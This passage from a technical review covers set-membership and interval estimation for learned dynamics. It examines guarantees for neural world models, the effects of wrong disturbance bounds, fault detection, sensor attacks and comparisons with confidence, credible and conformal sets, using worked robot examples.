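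Khajenejad and colleagues prove that the intervals always contain the true x and q. The proof is again an induction. If the intervals so far are correct, the stored data are correct, so the envelopes enclose h and the next intervals are correct too. They also prove that the envelopes never loosen, since the data set only grows. (The 2020 paper prints the lower envelope with the allowance for inexact inputs added instead of subtracted. This looks like a slip, and a later paper subtracts it.)

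Neither result limits the width of the intervals, but the 2020 paper gives a test for this that the designer can run in advance. The test combines linear bounds on f, g and h into a single number, and the widths stay bounded if this number is at most 1. In the paper's simulation, with two state variables and two unknown inputs, the number was 1.1, yet the widths settled to steady values. Khajenejad and colleagues explain that the test uses linear bounds valid over the whole state space, while the running observer computes tighter ones for its current box. The test was too strict in this case, but a designer whose system fails it has no guarantee of bounded widths before the observer runs.

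Computing new linear bounds at every step also makes the method slow. Khajenejad and Jin (2025), in *Computationally Efficient State and Model Estimation via Interval Observers*, replace this optimisation with a formula. For each stored data point, the new observer finds the corner of the current box farthest from that point, evaluates the limit there, and then keeps the tightest of these limits. The result is sound, but it can be looser than the envelope because the farthest corner may differ from one data point to the next. In the original two-point example, the upper envelope on the box from 0.4 to 0.8 never exceeds 2.35, while the formula gives 2.7. The new observer also drops the intersection step and corrects its bounds with fixed gains, like the linear interval observers.

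Khajenejad and Jin tested both methods on a simulated predator-prey system with two populations and one unknown input. Sensors measured each population to within 0.1 every hundredth of a second:

| | 2020 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| 250 steps | 1,081 s | 0.12 s |
| 2,000 steps | stopped by hand after almost ten hours | 0.195 s |
| Intervals over 250 steps | tighter | wider |

The 1,081 seconds are about 18 minutes, not almost three hours as stated in the paper. The 2020 method took about 4.3 seconds per step, over 400 times too slow to keep up with the readings, while the 2025 method took half a millisecond.

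The gain in speed comes at the expense of learning. In the 2020 observer, the intersection brings in fresh information about q whenever a sensor responds to it. In the 2025 observer, the interval for the next q is the envelopes' own prediction plus a correction term. The true value of that term is zero, so its upper bound can't be negative and its lower bound can't be positive, which means that the correction can only widen the interval. Storing the result as a data point teaches the agent nothing. In the example, it would store [0.4, 2.1] for h(0.5). That limits h(0.6) to [0.2, 2.3], and the agent already had [0.6, 2.3]. Khajenejad and Jin's theorem that the envelopes never loosen remains true, but it is equally true of envelopes that never change. (This assumes that the observer pairs each state with the value of q that follows it, as the definition of h requires. The printed formulas use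 the value at the same step, which is nearly right only if q changes slowly.)

The 2025 guarantee of bounded widths also has a gap. Its condition requires h to have a Lipschitz constant below 1. A quantity that changes slowly compared with the time step does not meet this requirement, because its next value rises one for one with its present value. The unknown input in the paper's own example is such a quantity. No choice of gains can satisfy the condition as printed, because it relies on an inequality that bounds the next width of q by the present width plus nonnegative terms. That bound can't shrink. Khajenejad and Jin report gains from a numerical solver, so they may have solved a different version. The simulation is good evidence that the method is fast, but the paper does not establish that its intervals stay narrow.

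*Learning-Based Resilient Interval Observers for Nonlinear Discrete-Time Bounded-Error Systems* (Rohit, Bonab and colleagues, 2026) presents the same combination of envelopes and fixed gains. The researchers state the same guarantees and again report that the method needs far less computation than optimisation-based methods.

All three papers assume that the agent knows how its sensors work. *Set-based State Estimation with Probabilistic Consistency Guarantee under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) drops this assumption and learns both the dynamics and the sensor function as Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a spread to each prediction. The algorithm turns these spreads into zonotopes that contain the true state at every time step with high probability, a weaker guarantee than the certainty a Lipschitz constant provides.

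### Neural networks with a bounded error

A neural world model fits into all these methods if someone can bound its error. Let N be the network and write

x(t+1) = N(x(t), u(t)) + r(x(t), u(t)) + w(t),

where r is the error of the network's prediction, apart from the disturbance. If r never exceeds some limit ρ in the region where the agent operates, the agent can treat it as a second disturbance. Prediction and intersection then work as before, and the sets are sound.

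The hard part is finding ρ, because a sound bound must cover the largest error anywhere the agent might go, and testing finds only the largest error among the test cases. Suppose engineers test the robot's network on commands of up to 1 and find no error above 0.05. At a command of 2, the robot skids and travels 2.6, so the error is 0.6, twelve times the supposed limit. Planners make such cases more likely because they favour actions with over-optimistic predictions.

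Hidden variables can make test errors misleading even for familiar commands. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) studies systems in which unobserved variables make the statistics of logged data differ from those the agent encounters when it acts. For example, human drivers may slow down when they see ice, while the system logging their trips doesn't detect it. All the fast driving in the logs would then be on dry roads. A network trained on these logs can predict stopping distances accurately on held-out trips but be badly wrong when an agent drives fast on ice.

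A Lipschitz constant can extend a tested error bound to untested points, but the extended bound can be much looser. If the real dynamics have constant 2 and the network has constant 3, their difference can change at a rate of up to 5. Suppose the network's error is at most 0.02 at every point of a grid with spacing 0.1. Halfway between two neighbouring points, the error could be as large as 0.02 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.27. Further training that halved the error at the grid points would lower this only to 0.26. The grid still has 10ⁿ cells, so the network has not removed the need for data.

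It can reduce that need if its error varies slowly. Khajenejad and Jin note that when part of h is known, the designer can subtract it and learn only the remainder. An imperfect trained network can serve as the known part, and the envelopes then bound its error. If that error is between −0.1 and 0.1 at the inputs 0 and 1 and has a constant of 0.2, it lies between −0.2 and 0.2 at 0.5. That interval is 0.4 wide, compared with 1.7 when the agent had to bound h itself with a constant of 2. But small test errors do not establish the constant of 0.2, which requires showing that the network matches the slopes of the real dynamics as well as their values.

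Formally verifying a neural world model does not bound its error about the real system either. A verifier can compute a range that provably contains a network's output for every input in a given box. When the network is a car's controller, this range bounds the commands the real car receives. When the network is a world model, the range bounds only the model's predictions, so the real robot's motion can fall outside it if the robot coasts and the model ignores this.

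Engineers can also use statistical methods such as conformal calibration to set the error bound from past errors. This replaces the unproved limit ρ with one that holds with a stated probability, if future cases resemble past ones in the way the method assumes.

### When the model learns its own state

A sound set contains the true value, so a true value must exist. The robot has a real position whether or not any model represents it. Many neural world models, however, use a latent state, which is an internal vector of numbers, and nothing outside the network makes one vector the true one. Two networks trained on the same data can use unrelated vectors and predict equally well.

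A designer could define the true latent state as the vector the network would compute from perfect sensor readings, and then bound how much sensor errors can change that vector. That makes soundness meaningful again, but it may not make the agent safe. Suppose a network gives wet and dry floors the same vector because the difference never affected the reward in training. The robot needs 0.1 metres to stop on a dry floor and 0.6 metres on a wet one. A set containing only that vector is sound and has zero width, yet the agent can't tell whether it will stop in time. Wang and colleagues warn of this danger.

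The designer could instead bound future sensor readings, which do have true values. This works well for a position sensor but badly for a camera. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. If an obstacle's edge might be one pixel further left or right, each pixel along that edge could show either obstacle or background, and giving each pixel its own range allows every combination. Deciding whether the path is clear in all of those images requires a second model, whose errors also need a bound.

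An algorithm trained in a simulator may have access to the true state. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2024) uses this access to learn a latent model and a rule for updating the agent's belief in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard model of decision-making with a hidden state. The method has guarantees on the quality of the approximation, but the belief is a probability distribution over latent states rather than a set guaranteed to contain the true state. The guarantees also apply to the training environment, and carry over to a real robot only as far as the simulator matches it.

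### Belief sets in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. When the state is hidden, such agents commonly represent their beliefs as a Gaussian distribution or a cloud of sampled states. In *Set-membership Belief State-based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a set instead, arguing that probability estimates can lead to wrong decisions when the noise is too irregular to model accurately.

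Wei and colleagues' agent has two parts. A learned filter updates a bounded set of possible states from each action and observation, and a controller chooses the next action based on that set. The algorithm trains both parts together by minimising one overall loss, so the filter learns sets that are useful for control as well as consistent with the observations. A theorem gives the form of the updated set and the conditions under which it exists. They say that these sets always contain the true state if the noise is unknown but bounded.

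That guarantee is hard to extend to the trained networks. The filter relies on learned functions for both how states change and what the sensors measure. Training reduces the average loss on the data but does not limit the largest error. Neither the paper's abstract nor Wei and colleagues' slides give a bound on the networks' error. Without one, the theorem covers only an agent whose learned functions are correct to within the assumed noise limits, and training does not ensure this. This is the problem of finding ρ again, except that the networks also define the set.

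Wei and colleagues tested their method on a noisy version of Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks in which robots pursue goals while avoiding hazards. They compared average return, the total reward per episode, on six tasks and report that their method outperformed the best existing ones. On two of the tasks, a simple robot reaching a goal and a four-legged robot pressing buttons, they also removed parts of the method in turn and measured the return, the safety cost per episode and the overall rate of safety cost.

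These results suggest that a set can be a useful input for a controller. They don't show that the sets were sound, because an agent can get a high return with a set that often misses the true state. The direct test would count how often the simulator's true state fell outside the set, both on familiar tasks and on tasks that differ from those in training.

### Learned summaries for worst-case control

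Another approach requires only that the agent's summary of the past support good decisions, not that it identify the true latent state. Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2023) develop this approach in *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* for disturbances that are bounded but have unknown distributions. The agent aims to minimise the highest cost it could incur at any step.

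In principle, the agent can find the best action by working backwards from the final step. Let m be its memory, meaning all past readings and actions, and let V(m) be the highest cost it must still accept if it acts as well as possible. Then

V(m) = min over u of max( worst cost now, worst V(m′) ),

where m′ is the memory one step later and "worst" covers everything the disturbances could cause. The number of possible memories makes this impractical. With ten possible readings and five commands, there are about 10¹⁷ memories after ten steps.

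An information state is a summary of the memory that keeps everything relevant to this calculation. One example is the set of states consistent with the memory, which an exact set-membership filter computes. If two histories both leave the robot somewhere in [1.8, 2.1], the best next command is the same for both, so the agent doesn't need to remember which one occurred.

For large systems, even this set can be too complicated, so Dave and colleagues use an approximate information state, a summary that has to predict the worst cost and its own next value only to within certain errors. They prove that planning with this summary loses at most a bounded amount of worst-case performance compared with the best possible strategy. Their theory assumes that all quantities are bounded and that costs change at a limited rate. A small change in a reading must also mean only a small change in the set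 of disturbances that could have caused it.

The definition refers only to actions, readings and costs, so the summary needs no physical counterpart. An agent can learn it from those data without knowing the system's equations, as Dave and colleagues illustrate with a reinforcement learning example. For latent world models, such a summary is a more promising target than containment. However, it protects only against harms that the cost measures, so it would need to account for the wet floor only if sliding into the wall had a cost.

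The loss bound also depends on the summary's prediction errors, which are hard to estimate from data when the predictions concern worst cases. Suppose each disturbance on the robot is drawn uniformly at random between −0.1 and 0.1. The worst case for hitting the wall is ten pushes of nearly 0.1 in a row towards it. The chance that all ten exceed 0.09 is about 1 in 10¹³. A million random training runs would almost certainly include nothing close to this, so a network trained on them could predict every run accurately while underestimating the worst outcome. The agent could use an adversary in a simulator to search for bad cases, but then it would again depend on the simulator. Otherwise, someone has to prove a limit on the errors by other means.

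### Large latent and video world models

As of December 2026, no published method appears to compute a set guaranteed to contain the physical state from a large latent or video world model. The joint observers come closest to learning a model while keeping a proof of containment, but their simulations have only two state variables and one or two unknown inputs, with known sensor functions. The interval bounds for Mamba networks apply to more modern models, but they bound the network's internal state rather than the physical state.

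Tightening the bounds on a network's outputs is largely a matter of computing power, but more computing power would not bound the difference between the network and reality. For a video model, that bound would have to cover every scene the agent might encounter, and nobody has a justified Lipschitz constant for how scenes change. A ball that rolls past a kerb and one that clips it start from nearly identical images and end up far apart. Any constant large enough to cover such events would make the envelopes too wide to certify an action.

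## What happens when the assumed bounds are wrong

A set that is sound under the assumed bounds can exclude the truth if one of those bounds is too small. The agent can sometimes detect the mistake from its own data, but often it cannot.

### Four bounds for the same data

The robot moved 0.95 on a command of 1 and 1.70 on a command of 2. With a disturbance bound of 0.1, these moves limited its gain θ, the distance it travels per unit of command, to between 0.85 and 0.90. Suppose that bound is correct and θ is really 0.87, so the two disturbances were 0.08 and −0.04. The table shows what the agent would conclude from the same moves under different bounds. The last column gives the largest command it would consider safe from a position of exactly 2.0, with the wall at 3.0.

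| Assumed bound | Possible values of θ | Largest "safe" command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.88 to 0.885 | 1.05 |
| 0.06 | none | none |

The bound of 0.2 is safe but conservative. With a bound of 0.06, the first move implies that θ is at least 0.89 and the second implies that it is at most 0.88, so at least one assumption must be false.

The bound of 0.07 is the dangerous one because it gives an interval that excludes the true value, and the agent gets no warning. The interval is a tenth as wide as the correct one, so the estimate looks precise. The agent also uses the wrong bound when it plans. After a command of 1.05, a disturbance of 0.1 would put the robot at 3.01, just past the wall.

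An empty set therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. The bound may be too small, θ may have changed between the two moves, or the robot may still have been coasting. The assumptions may also be false when the set is not empty.

Some methods can't produce an empty set. The unconstrained zonotope of models, for example, consists of a centre and a margin, so it always contains something. With a bound of 0.06, it gives a range of 0.834 to 0.906 even though no value of θ fits the data.

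In their work on unbounded noise, Brändle and colleagues saw a similar difference when they simulated noise with a standard deviation 10% larger than assumed. Their own set became empty once there was enough data. A competing method's set stayed non-empty and contained the true parameters in 93% of cases instead of the specified 95%. With 100 simulations, that shortfall could be chance, but the 95% guarantee no longer applied, and nothing in the competing method's output showed this.

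### Where the bounds come from

*Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026) suggests obtaining a disturbance bound from sensor noise figures, statistical analysis of variances or quantiles, or past experience. These are reasonable sources, but a bound obtained from them may still be exceeded. For example, disturbances exceed their 99.9% quantile once in a thousand steps on average, which is once every 100 seconds at ten steps per second.

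A larger bound makes the set less likely to exclude the true system, but the controller then has to work for more systems. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* (2025) points out that a smaller bound can make it easier to find a controller, although the guarantee fails if the true system lies outside the set. A designer who can't find a controller may therefore be tempted to reduce the bound until the calculation succeeds.

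### Bounds that are too loose

A loose bound preserves the guarantee but limits how much the agent can learn, as on the smooth floor, where disturbances never came near the assumed limit. If the agent assumes a limit of 0.2 and the real limit is 0.1, the interval for θ stays at least 0.2 wide no matter how many times the agent repeats a command of 1, and at least 0.1 wide if it repeats a command of 2 instead.

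Li and colleagues prove a general version for linear systems. Suppose the agent uses a bound ŵ that is larger than the true limit w_max. Their earlier formula for the probability that the model set's diameter exceeds δ now applies to the probability that it exceeds

δ + a₅√n_x(ŵ − w_max).

The set shrinks at the same rate as before, but the guarantee only extends down to a size proportional to the excess. The constant a₅ is smaller when the data excite the system more strongly, consistent with the robot example, where larger commands helped. Lu and colleagues also derive convergence rates for model sets of fixed complexity when the bound is not known exactly.

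The theorem keeps its earlier assumptions, including that disturbances come close to the real limit on both sides. If the floor slopes so that disturbances range from 0 to 0.1, the bound of 0.1 is exact on one side and loose on the other. With a repeated command of 1, the interval then never becomes narrower than 0.1.

A loose bound can also matter when the agent saves memory by storing only the transitions that shrink its set substantially. *Online Coreset Selection for Learning Dynamic Systems* (Li, Shi and Shi, 2025) derives a limit on how far the resulting set can differ from the set computed from all the data.

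### Learning the bound from data

An agent that doesn't know the bound can estimate it. The natural estimate is the smallest bound for which at least one θ explains all the data:

w̄ = min over θ of max over t of |x(t+1) − θz(t)|

For the robot's two moves, w̄ is about 0.067, reached at θ = 0.883. If the agent used w̄ as its bound, its model set would contain only 0.883, so the agent would appear to know θ exactly even though that value is wrong.

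The natural estimate cannot exceed w_max, because the true θ explains the data with disturbances of at most w_max. Li and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. The first arises because the disturbances may not have reached w_max yet. The robot's largest disturbance was 0.08, which accounts for 0.02 of the 0.033 shortfall. The second arises because the estimate uses whichever θ makes the disturbances look smallest. This part is at most the diameter of the model set times the largest length of z(t), so it vanishes as the set shrinks.

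Their remedy, UCB-SME (set-membership estimation with an upper confidence bound), adds a margin δ_T to the estimate and builds the model set with the sum. For any ε below 1/3, the set contains the true θ with probability at least 1 − 3ε, and its diameter is at most of order √n_x δ_T. If disturbances approach their limit about as often as uniform ones do, the diameter is of order

n_x²(n_x + n_u)² / T,

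apart from logarithmic factors. Compared with knowing the bound in advance, this is worse only by a factor of √n_x.

However, UCB-SME needs stronger assumptions to contain the truth. Learning the bound makes containment, and not just convergence, depend on randomness and excitation. The designer also has to know how often disturbances approach their limit to calculate δ_T. For a uniform disturbance, the chance of landing within ε of the upper limit is ε/(2w_max), so the calculation needs a prior upper bound on w_max, the number the agent is trying to learn.

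Suppose the robot crosses a door sill once every 10,000 steps on average, and each crossing pushes it by 0.3. After 1,000 steps, there is a 90% chance that it has never crossed one, in which case its estimate of the bound will be close to 0.1. A margin calculated for uniform disturbances would soon be far too small, but one that allowed for the sills would stay large until the robot had taken tens of thousands of steps.

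### Testing a model against data

Engineers can test a model by checking for an empty set, which control theorists call model invalidation. In *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), an optimisation program searches for states, disturbances and sensor errors that satisfy the model and its bounds and would reproduce the observations. If there are none, the data have invalidated the model. *Probabilistic and Set-based Model Invalidation and Estimation using LMIs* (2013) calls such results certificates of invalidity. If the bounds are correct, a machine that is working normally never fails the test.

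The test can miss a fault, though. Suppose θ is 1.0 and damage to a wheel would reduce it to 0.85. With a command of 1, a healthy robot moves between 0.9 and 1.1 and a damaged one between 0.75 and 0.95, so a move of 0.92 is consistent with both. With a command of 2, the ranges are 1.9 to 2.1 and 1.6 to 1.8. These don't overlap, so a single move shows whether the wheel is damaged. An agent can improve the test by choosing informative commands, if it has room to carry them out safely.

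*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) extends the test to models made of envelopes around past data. In the earlier example, h(0.5) had to lie between 0.4 and 2.1. An exact observation of 2.3 would mean that the Lipschitz constant is too small, the recorded data are wrong, or h depends on something the model leaves out. Using fewer data points makes the test faster but the envelopes less precise, so it rules out fewer wrong models.

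An agent can also compare new data with its existing parameter set. In *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (2024), a fault is certain if no parameter in the old set fits the newest data. Suppose the robot has narrowed θ to between 0.85 and 0.90, and a command of 1 then moves it only 0.62. That move is possible only if θ is between 0.52 and 0.72, so something has changed. The algorithm resets its sets and estimates the faulty system's parameters. But if it had stored a looser enclosure, such as 0.70 to 0.95, the two intervals would have overlapped and it would have missed the fault.

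### Detecting faults around a neural controller

Tight intervals matter for the same reason when a neural network controls the system. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes an interval observer for adaptive cruise control that allows for disturbances and sensor noise. The observer raises an alarm if the command applied to the car is outside the range the network could have produced, or if a sensor reading is outside the interval predicted one step earlier.

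They computed the network's range in two ways. They used the layer-by-layer method that Xiang used, which ignores that neurons share inputs, and an optimisation that accounts for this sharing and gives the tightest possible range. For a network with ten neurons in each hidden layer, the optimisation took about 6 of the 100 milliseconds available per step.

In one simulation, a fault added an oscillation of up to 0.3 metres per second squared to the acceleration command. The tight range revealed the fault, but the loose one did not. In two others, a faulty sensor or a cyberattack might have caused the error: the car in front transmitted a position that was wrong by up to 5 metres in one, and a speed that was wrong by up to 1 metre per second in the other. Neither range for the command revealed these errors, because they changed the network's output too little, but the check on the predicted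 distance between the cars revealed both. The simulated sensor noise was very small, at most 0.001 in each reading, so a real system would probably need wider intervals and would miss more faults.

### Prediction error as a stop signal

A large neural world model usually has no proven error bound, but an agent can still compare the model's predictions with what happens. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, did this with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a controller together with a world model. The world model normally has no further use after training, but they kept it running, had it predict the next 16 steps, and averaged the difference between the predictions and the observations. If this error exceeds a threshold, the agent can trigger an emergency stop.

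In one simulation, gravity increased by 50% while a two-legged figure was walking. The figure kept falling, and the error rose with each fall. Hitting a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick as it flew around a square also caused a clear peak in the error.

A test with a simulated robot arm shows that the threshold can be hard to choose. Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint while the arm was holding a ball in place. The average observation error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, but it had already reached about 1.5 during normal operation, when the arm picked up the ball and moved it into position. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have stopped the healthy arm. Other signals did better in this case. The error in the predicted reward rose sharply, and the elbow's speed differed clearly from its prediction.

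Some of the changes they tried did not stand out from noise in the average error, so they suggest monitoring individual variables instead. They also warn that prediction error is not a direct measure of safety. A large error may be harmless, and a model that leaves out whether the floor is wet can predict well until the robot has to brake. The signal can also come late, because the full 16-step comparison is available only after those steps have passed. The signal responded to several kinds of change in their tests, but they report individual runs and give no rates of false alarms or missed faults.

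### Outliers

Sensors occasionally return readings that are completely wrong. Suppose three sensors, each with an assumed error of at most 0.2, place the robot at 2.0, 2.1 and 1.0. The intervals [1.8, 2.2], [1.9, 2.3] and [0.8, 1.2] have no point in common. An error bound wide enough to cover every possible malfunction would make the sensors nearly useless.

The relaxed intersection assumes instead that at most q of the readings are wrong, and keeps every point that lies in all but q of the intervals. With q = 1, the robot must be in at least two of the three intervals, which gives [1.9, 2.2]. This tolerance can make the estimate wider than necessary when all the sensors are working. Readings of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 have an ordinary intersection of [2.1, 2.2], but the relaxed intersection is [1.9, 2.3], four times as wide.

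*Contractor Filters* (Rohou, 2026) applies this idea to moving robots. The filter assumes at most q outliers in any window of ℓ readings, and uses the motion model to carry older readings forward to the present. If this assumption and the other bounds hold, the resulting set contains the true state.

In simulations, Rohou made one reading in eight an outlier and allowed for two in every ten. The set contained the true state in every configuration tested. Rohou calls this allowance conservative, but if outliers are exactly eight readings apart, a quarter of all windows of ten contain two, so allowing for only one would have broken the assumption.

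An agent can also respond to an empty set by enlarging its error bounds. *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026) finds the smallest enlargement for which the set contains a ball of a chosen radius. The new bounds are consistent with the measurements but may still be wrong. In the three-sensor example, enlarging all the bounds equally until the intervals just meet would place the robot at 1.55, which is far from all three readings. Enlarging only the third sensor's bound would place it at 1.9.

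### Dynamics that change

If the parameters drift, old data become misleading. Suppose a fresh battery raises the robot's gain from 0.87 to 0.95, while the agent still believes that θ is constant and lies between 0.85 and 0.90. If disturbances on the current floor stay below 0.04, a command of 1 moves the robot between 0.91 and 0.99. The agent assumes disturbances of up to 0.1, so each of these moves is consistent with some value in the old set, and the set never becomes empty. It narrows towards [0.89, 0.90], so more data make the agent more certain of a wrong value.

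At position 2.0, the agent would then consider a command of 1.0 safe. If a disturbance of 0.1 finally occurred, the robot would move 1.05. That move would empty the set and reveal the error, but also take the robot past the wall.

The remedy is to assume a limit on how fast the parameters can change. *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017) uses this limit to turn each past measurement into a set that must contain the current parameters, then intersects these sets. If θ can change by at most 0.01 per step, an interval of [0.85, 0.90] from ten steps ago becomes [0.75, 1.00]. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (2019) proves that, for a model with a changing offset, the set always contains the true value if the paper's assumptions hold, and so never becomes empty.

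Old measurements eventually constrain the parameters too loosely to help, so the agent can drop them. *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (2025), which concerns one spacecraft freeing a stuck part on another, builds its parameter set from a fixed number of recent steps. It also widens the set for future steps so that the planner allows for later changes. A sudden fault can still violate the assumed limit on the rate of change.

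### Deliberate attacks

An attacker who only chooses disturbances within the assumed bounds cannot make a sound set exclude the truth, because the proofs rely only on the size of the disturbances. Rohou illustrated this by simulating a robot that located itself by its distance from a beacon, with errors that stayed within the bounds but were biased to one side. The simulations compared a set-based filter with a particle filter, a probabilistic estimator that represents its belief by a cloud of sampled states. The particle filter assumed that ordinary errors were centred on zero, and it succeeded if at least one of its 100,000 samples was always within 5 metres of the truth. It succeeded in 99% of runs without bias, in 61% when the bias was 15% of the bound, and in none when the bias was 35% or more. The set-based filter's set always contained the truth, as its proof guarantees for errors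 within the bounds. Rohou did not test errors that broke the set-based filter's own assumptions.

An attacker whose disturbances stay within the bounds can still prevent the agent from learning the true parameter. Brändle and colleagues note that a disturbance proportional to z(t) looks exactly like a different parameter. If an attacker adds 0.05u to each of the robot's moves, where u is the command, a gain of 0.87 looks like 0.92. For commands of up to 2, this disturbance never exceeds 0.1, so both values stay in the model set however long the agent observes. Learned bounds are more vulnerable, because an attacker can keep the disturbances small while the agent estimates the bound and then increase them.

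Tampering with sensors can push their errors outside the assumed bounds. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) intersects the sets from different groups of sensors and keeps the union of the results, so that the true state stays included. A large false signal produces empty intersections, which the algorithm discards. A stealthy signal stays close enough to the untampered readings to avoid being discarded, and the number of sets the algorithm tracks can then grow over time. Niazi (2022), in *Resilient Set-based State Estimation for Linear Time-Invariant Systems Using Zonotopes*, also guarantees that the set contains the true state when the attacks on the sensors vary over time.

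This kind of protection requires enough uncompromised sensors. Suppose the robot is at 2.0 and the agent assumes that an attacker controls at most one of its three sensors. If the attacker controls two and makes them report 1.0 and 1.1, both readings are consistent with a position in [0.9, 1.2], so the agent discards the correct reading of 2.0 as false. With θ = 1, it would consider a command of 1.7 safe, but that command would send the robot far beyond the wall.

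## Comparison with probabilistic sets

A designer who cannot justify a hard limit on the disturbances can settle for a set that contains the true value with a stated probability. Designers can build such a set in several ways, and a probability such as 95% means something different in each.

### What each set promises

A set-membership set has no probability attached because it contains the true value in every run that respects the assumed bounds. In *Connections and Differences between Covariance-Based and Bound-Based Information Fusion*, Norton contrasts bounds with covariance, the usual measure of statistical spread. A covariance describes a whole ensemble of possible errors, while a bound applies to each error individually.

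For a linear model, the standard probabilistic set is a confidence ellipsoid. Its centre is the least-squares estimate θ̂, the parameter values that make the sum of squared residuals smallest. Take one row of θ, with d unknown numbers, and let V be the sum of z(t)z(t)ᵀ over all transitions so far. If the disturbances are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and known standard deviation σ, the ellipsoid is

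{ θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ σ²c }

c comes from the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. For one parameter and 95% confidence, it is 3.84. The robot's two moves, 0.95 on a command of 1 and 1.70 on a command of 2, give θ̂ = 0.87 and V = 5. Disturbances spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 have a standard deviation of 0.058. Using this value for σ gives an interval for θ from 0.82 to 0.92. The set-membership interval from the same moves was 0.85 to 0.90.

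The true θ is fixed. If the robot repeated the two moves many times and computed an interval from each dataset, 95% of those intervals would contain θ.

A Bayesian credible set treats θ itself as random. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses its beliefs before seeing the data. It updates the prior with the data and keeps a region that holds 95% of the updated probability. That 95% reflects the agent's own beliefs, so a bad prior can make the set wrong. Suppose the manufacturer's specification leads a designer to choose a bell-shaped prior centred on 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.03. After the same two moves, the 95% credible interval is 0.89 to 0.96, which excludes a true gain of 0.87. Baumgärtner, Simpson and Diehl (2026) note in *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty* that deriving credible sets is often intractable even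 when the distributions are known exactly, with rare exceptions such as a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise.

Conformal prediction bounds the next outcome instead of the parameters. The designer runs the finished model on n fresh cases and records a score for each, such as the distance between the predicted and actual positions. For a permitted failure rate α, the radius q is the k-th smallest score, where

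k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 scores and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. The set for the next case contains all outcomes within q of the prediction, and it includes the actual outcome with probability at least 1 − α. If k is larger than n, the radius q is infinite, so 95% coverage requires at least 19 cases and 99.9% coverage requires at least 999.

The proof assumes the scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as it does for independent draws from one distribution. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1). The argument does not require the model to be correct. If the real robot coasts and the model leaves that out, the calibration errors include the effect of coasting, and q is large enough to allow for it.

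The probability here ranges over both the calibration cases and the new case, so an unlucky calibration set can still give a radius that is too small. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version. With confidence 1 − δ over the draw of n calibration cases, its radius covers new cases with probability at least 1 − α. This requires lowering the permitted failure rate from α to α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For 90% coverage with 95% confidence and 1,000 cases, the radius becomes the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st, and at least 150 cases are needed.

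Conformal coverage is also an average over situations. If one run in ten takes place on a wet floor, a 90% set could miss the true value in all of those runs and still meet its guarantee.

| Set | Contains | Main assumption | Probability ranges over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-membership | true state or parameters | every error within its bound | nothing, it holds in every run |
| Confidence ellipsoid | true parameters | random errors with mean zero and known scale | datasets |
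| Credible set | true state or parameters | correct prior and error distribution | the agent's own beliefs, given the data |
| Conformal set | next outcome | new case exchangeable with calibration cases | calibration draws and the new case |

As an easier substitute, engineers often train several copies of a network and treat the disagreement among them as the uncertainty. The copies usually share their data and differ only in their random starting weights, so this spread measures how much the randomness of training matters. It is not one of the sets above, because the starting weights are not a prior about the robot and nobody has compared the spread with actual errors. When the robot skidded on a command of 2, for instance, five networks trained only on smaller commands could all have predicted a move of 2.0, with a spread close to zero and an error of 0.6. A designer can still use the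 spread by dividing each calibration error by it and applying the quantile rule to the ratios. The guarantee then comes from the calibration, and the spread only affects where the set is wide or narrow.

### Worst cases and repeated chances

Suppose an agent's position error is the sum of 100 errors of at most 0.1 each, so the worst case is 10. If the errors are independent and uniform, the standard deviation of the sum is about 0.58, and the chance of a total beyond 3 in either direction is less than one in a million. An agent that guards against the worst case keeps a margin of 10, even though a margin of 3 would almost always be enough.

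This saving depends on the errors being independent. If a sloping floor adds an error of 0.1 at every step, the total after 100 steps is 10. Over those steps, an average bias of 0.03 uses up the whole margin of 3.

Norton accepts that bounds tend to be loose when several sources contribute to an error, but argues that this matters less in high dimensions because most of an ellipsoid's volume lies near its boundary. In 20 dimensions, 88% of the volume is more than nine tenths of the way from the center to the boundary. The conclusion doesn't follow for individual variables. If a point is equally likely to be anywhere in an n-dimensional ball, the variance of one coordinate is the squared radius divided by n + 2. A variance bound equal to the squared radius is therefore 7 times the actual variance in 5 dimensions and 22 times in 20.

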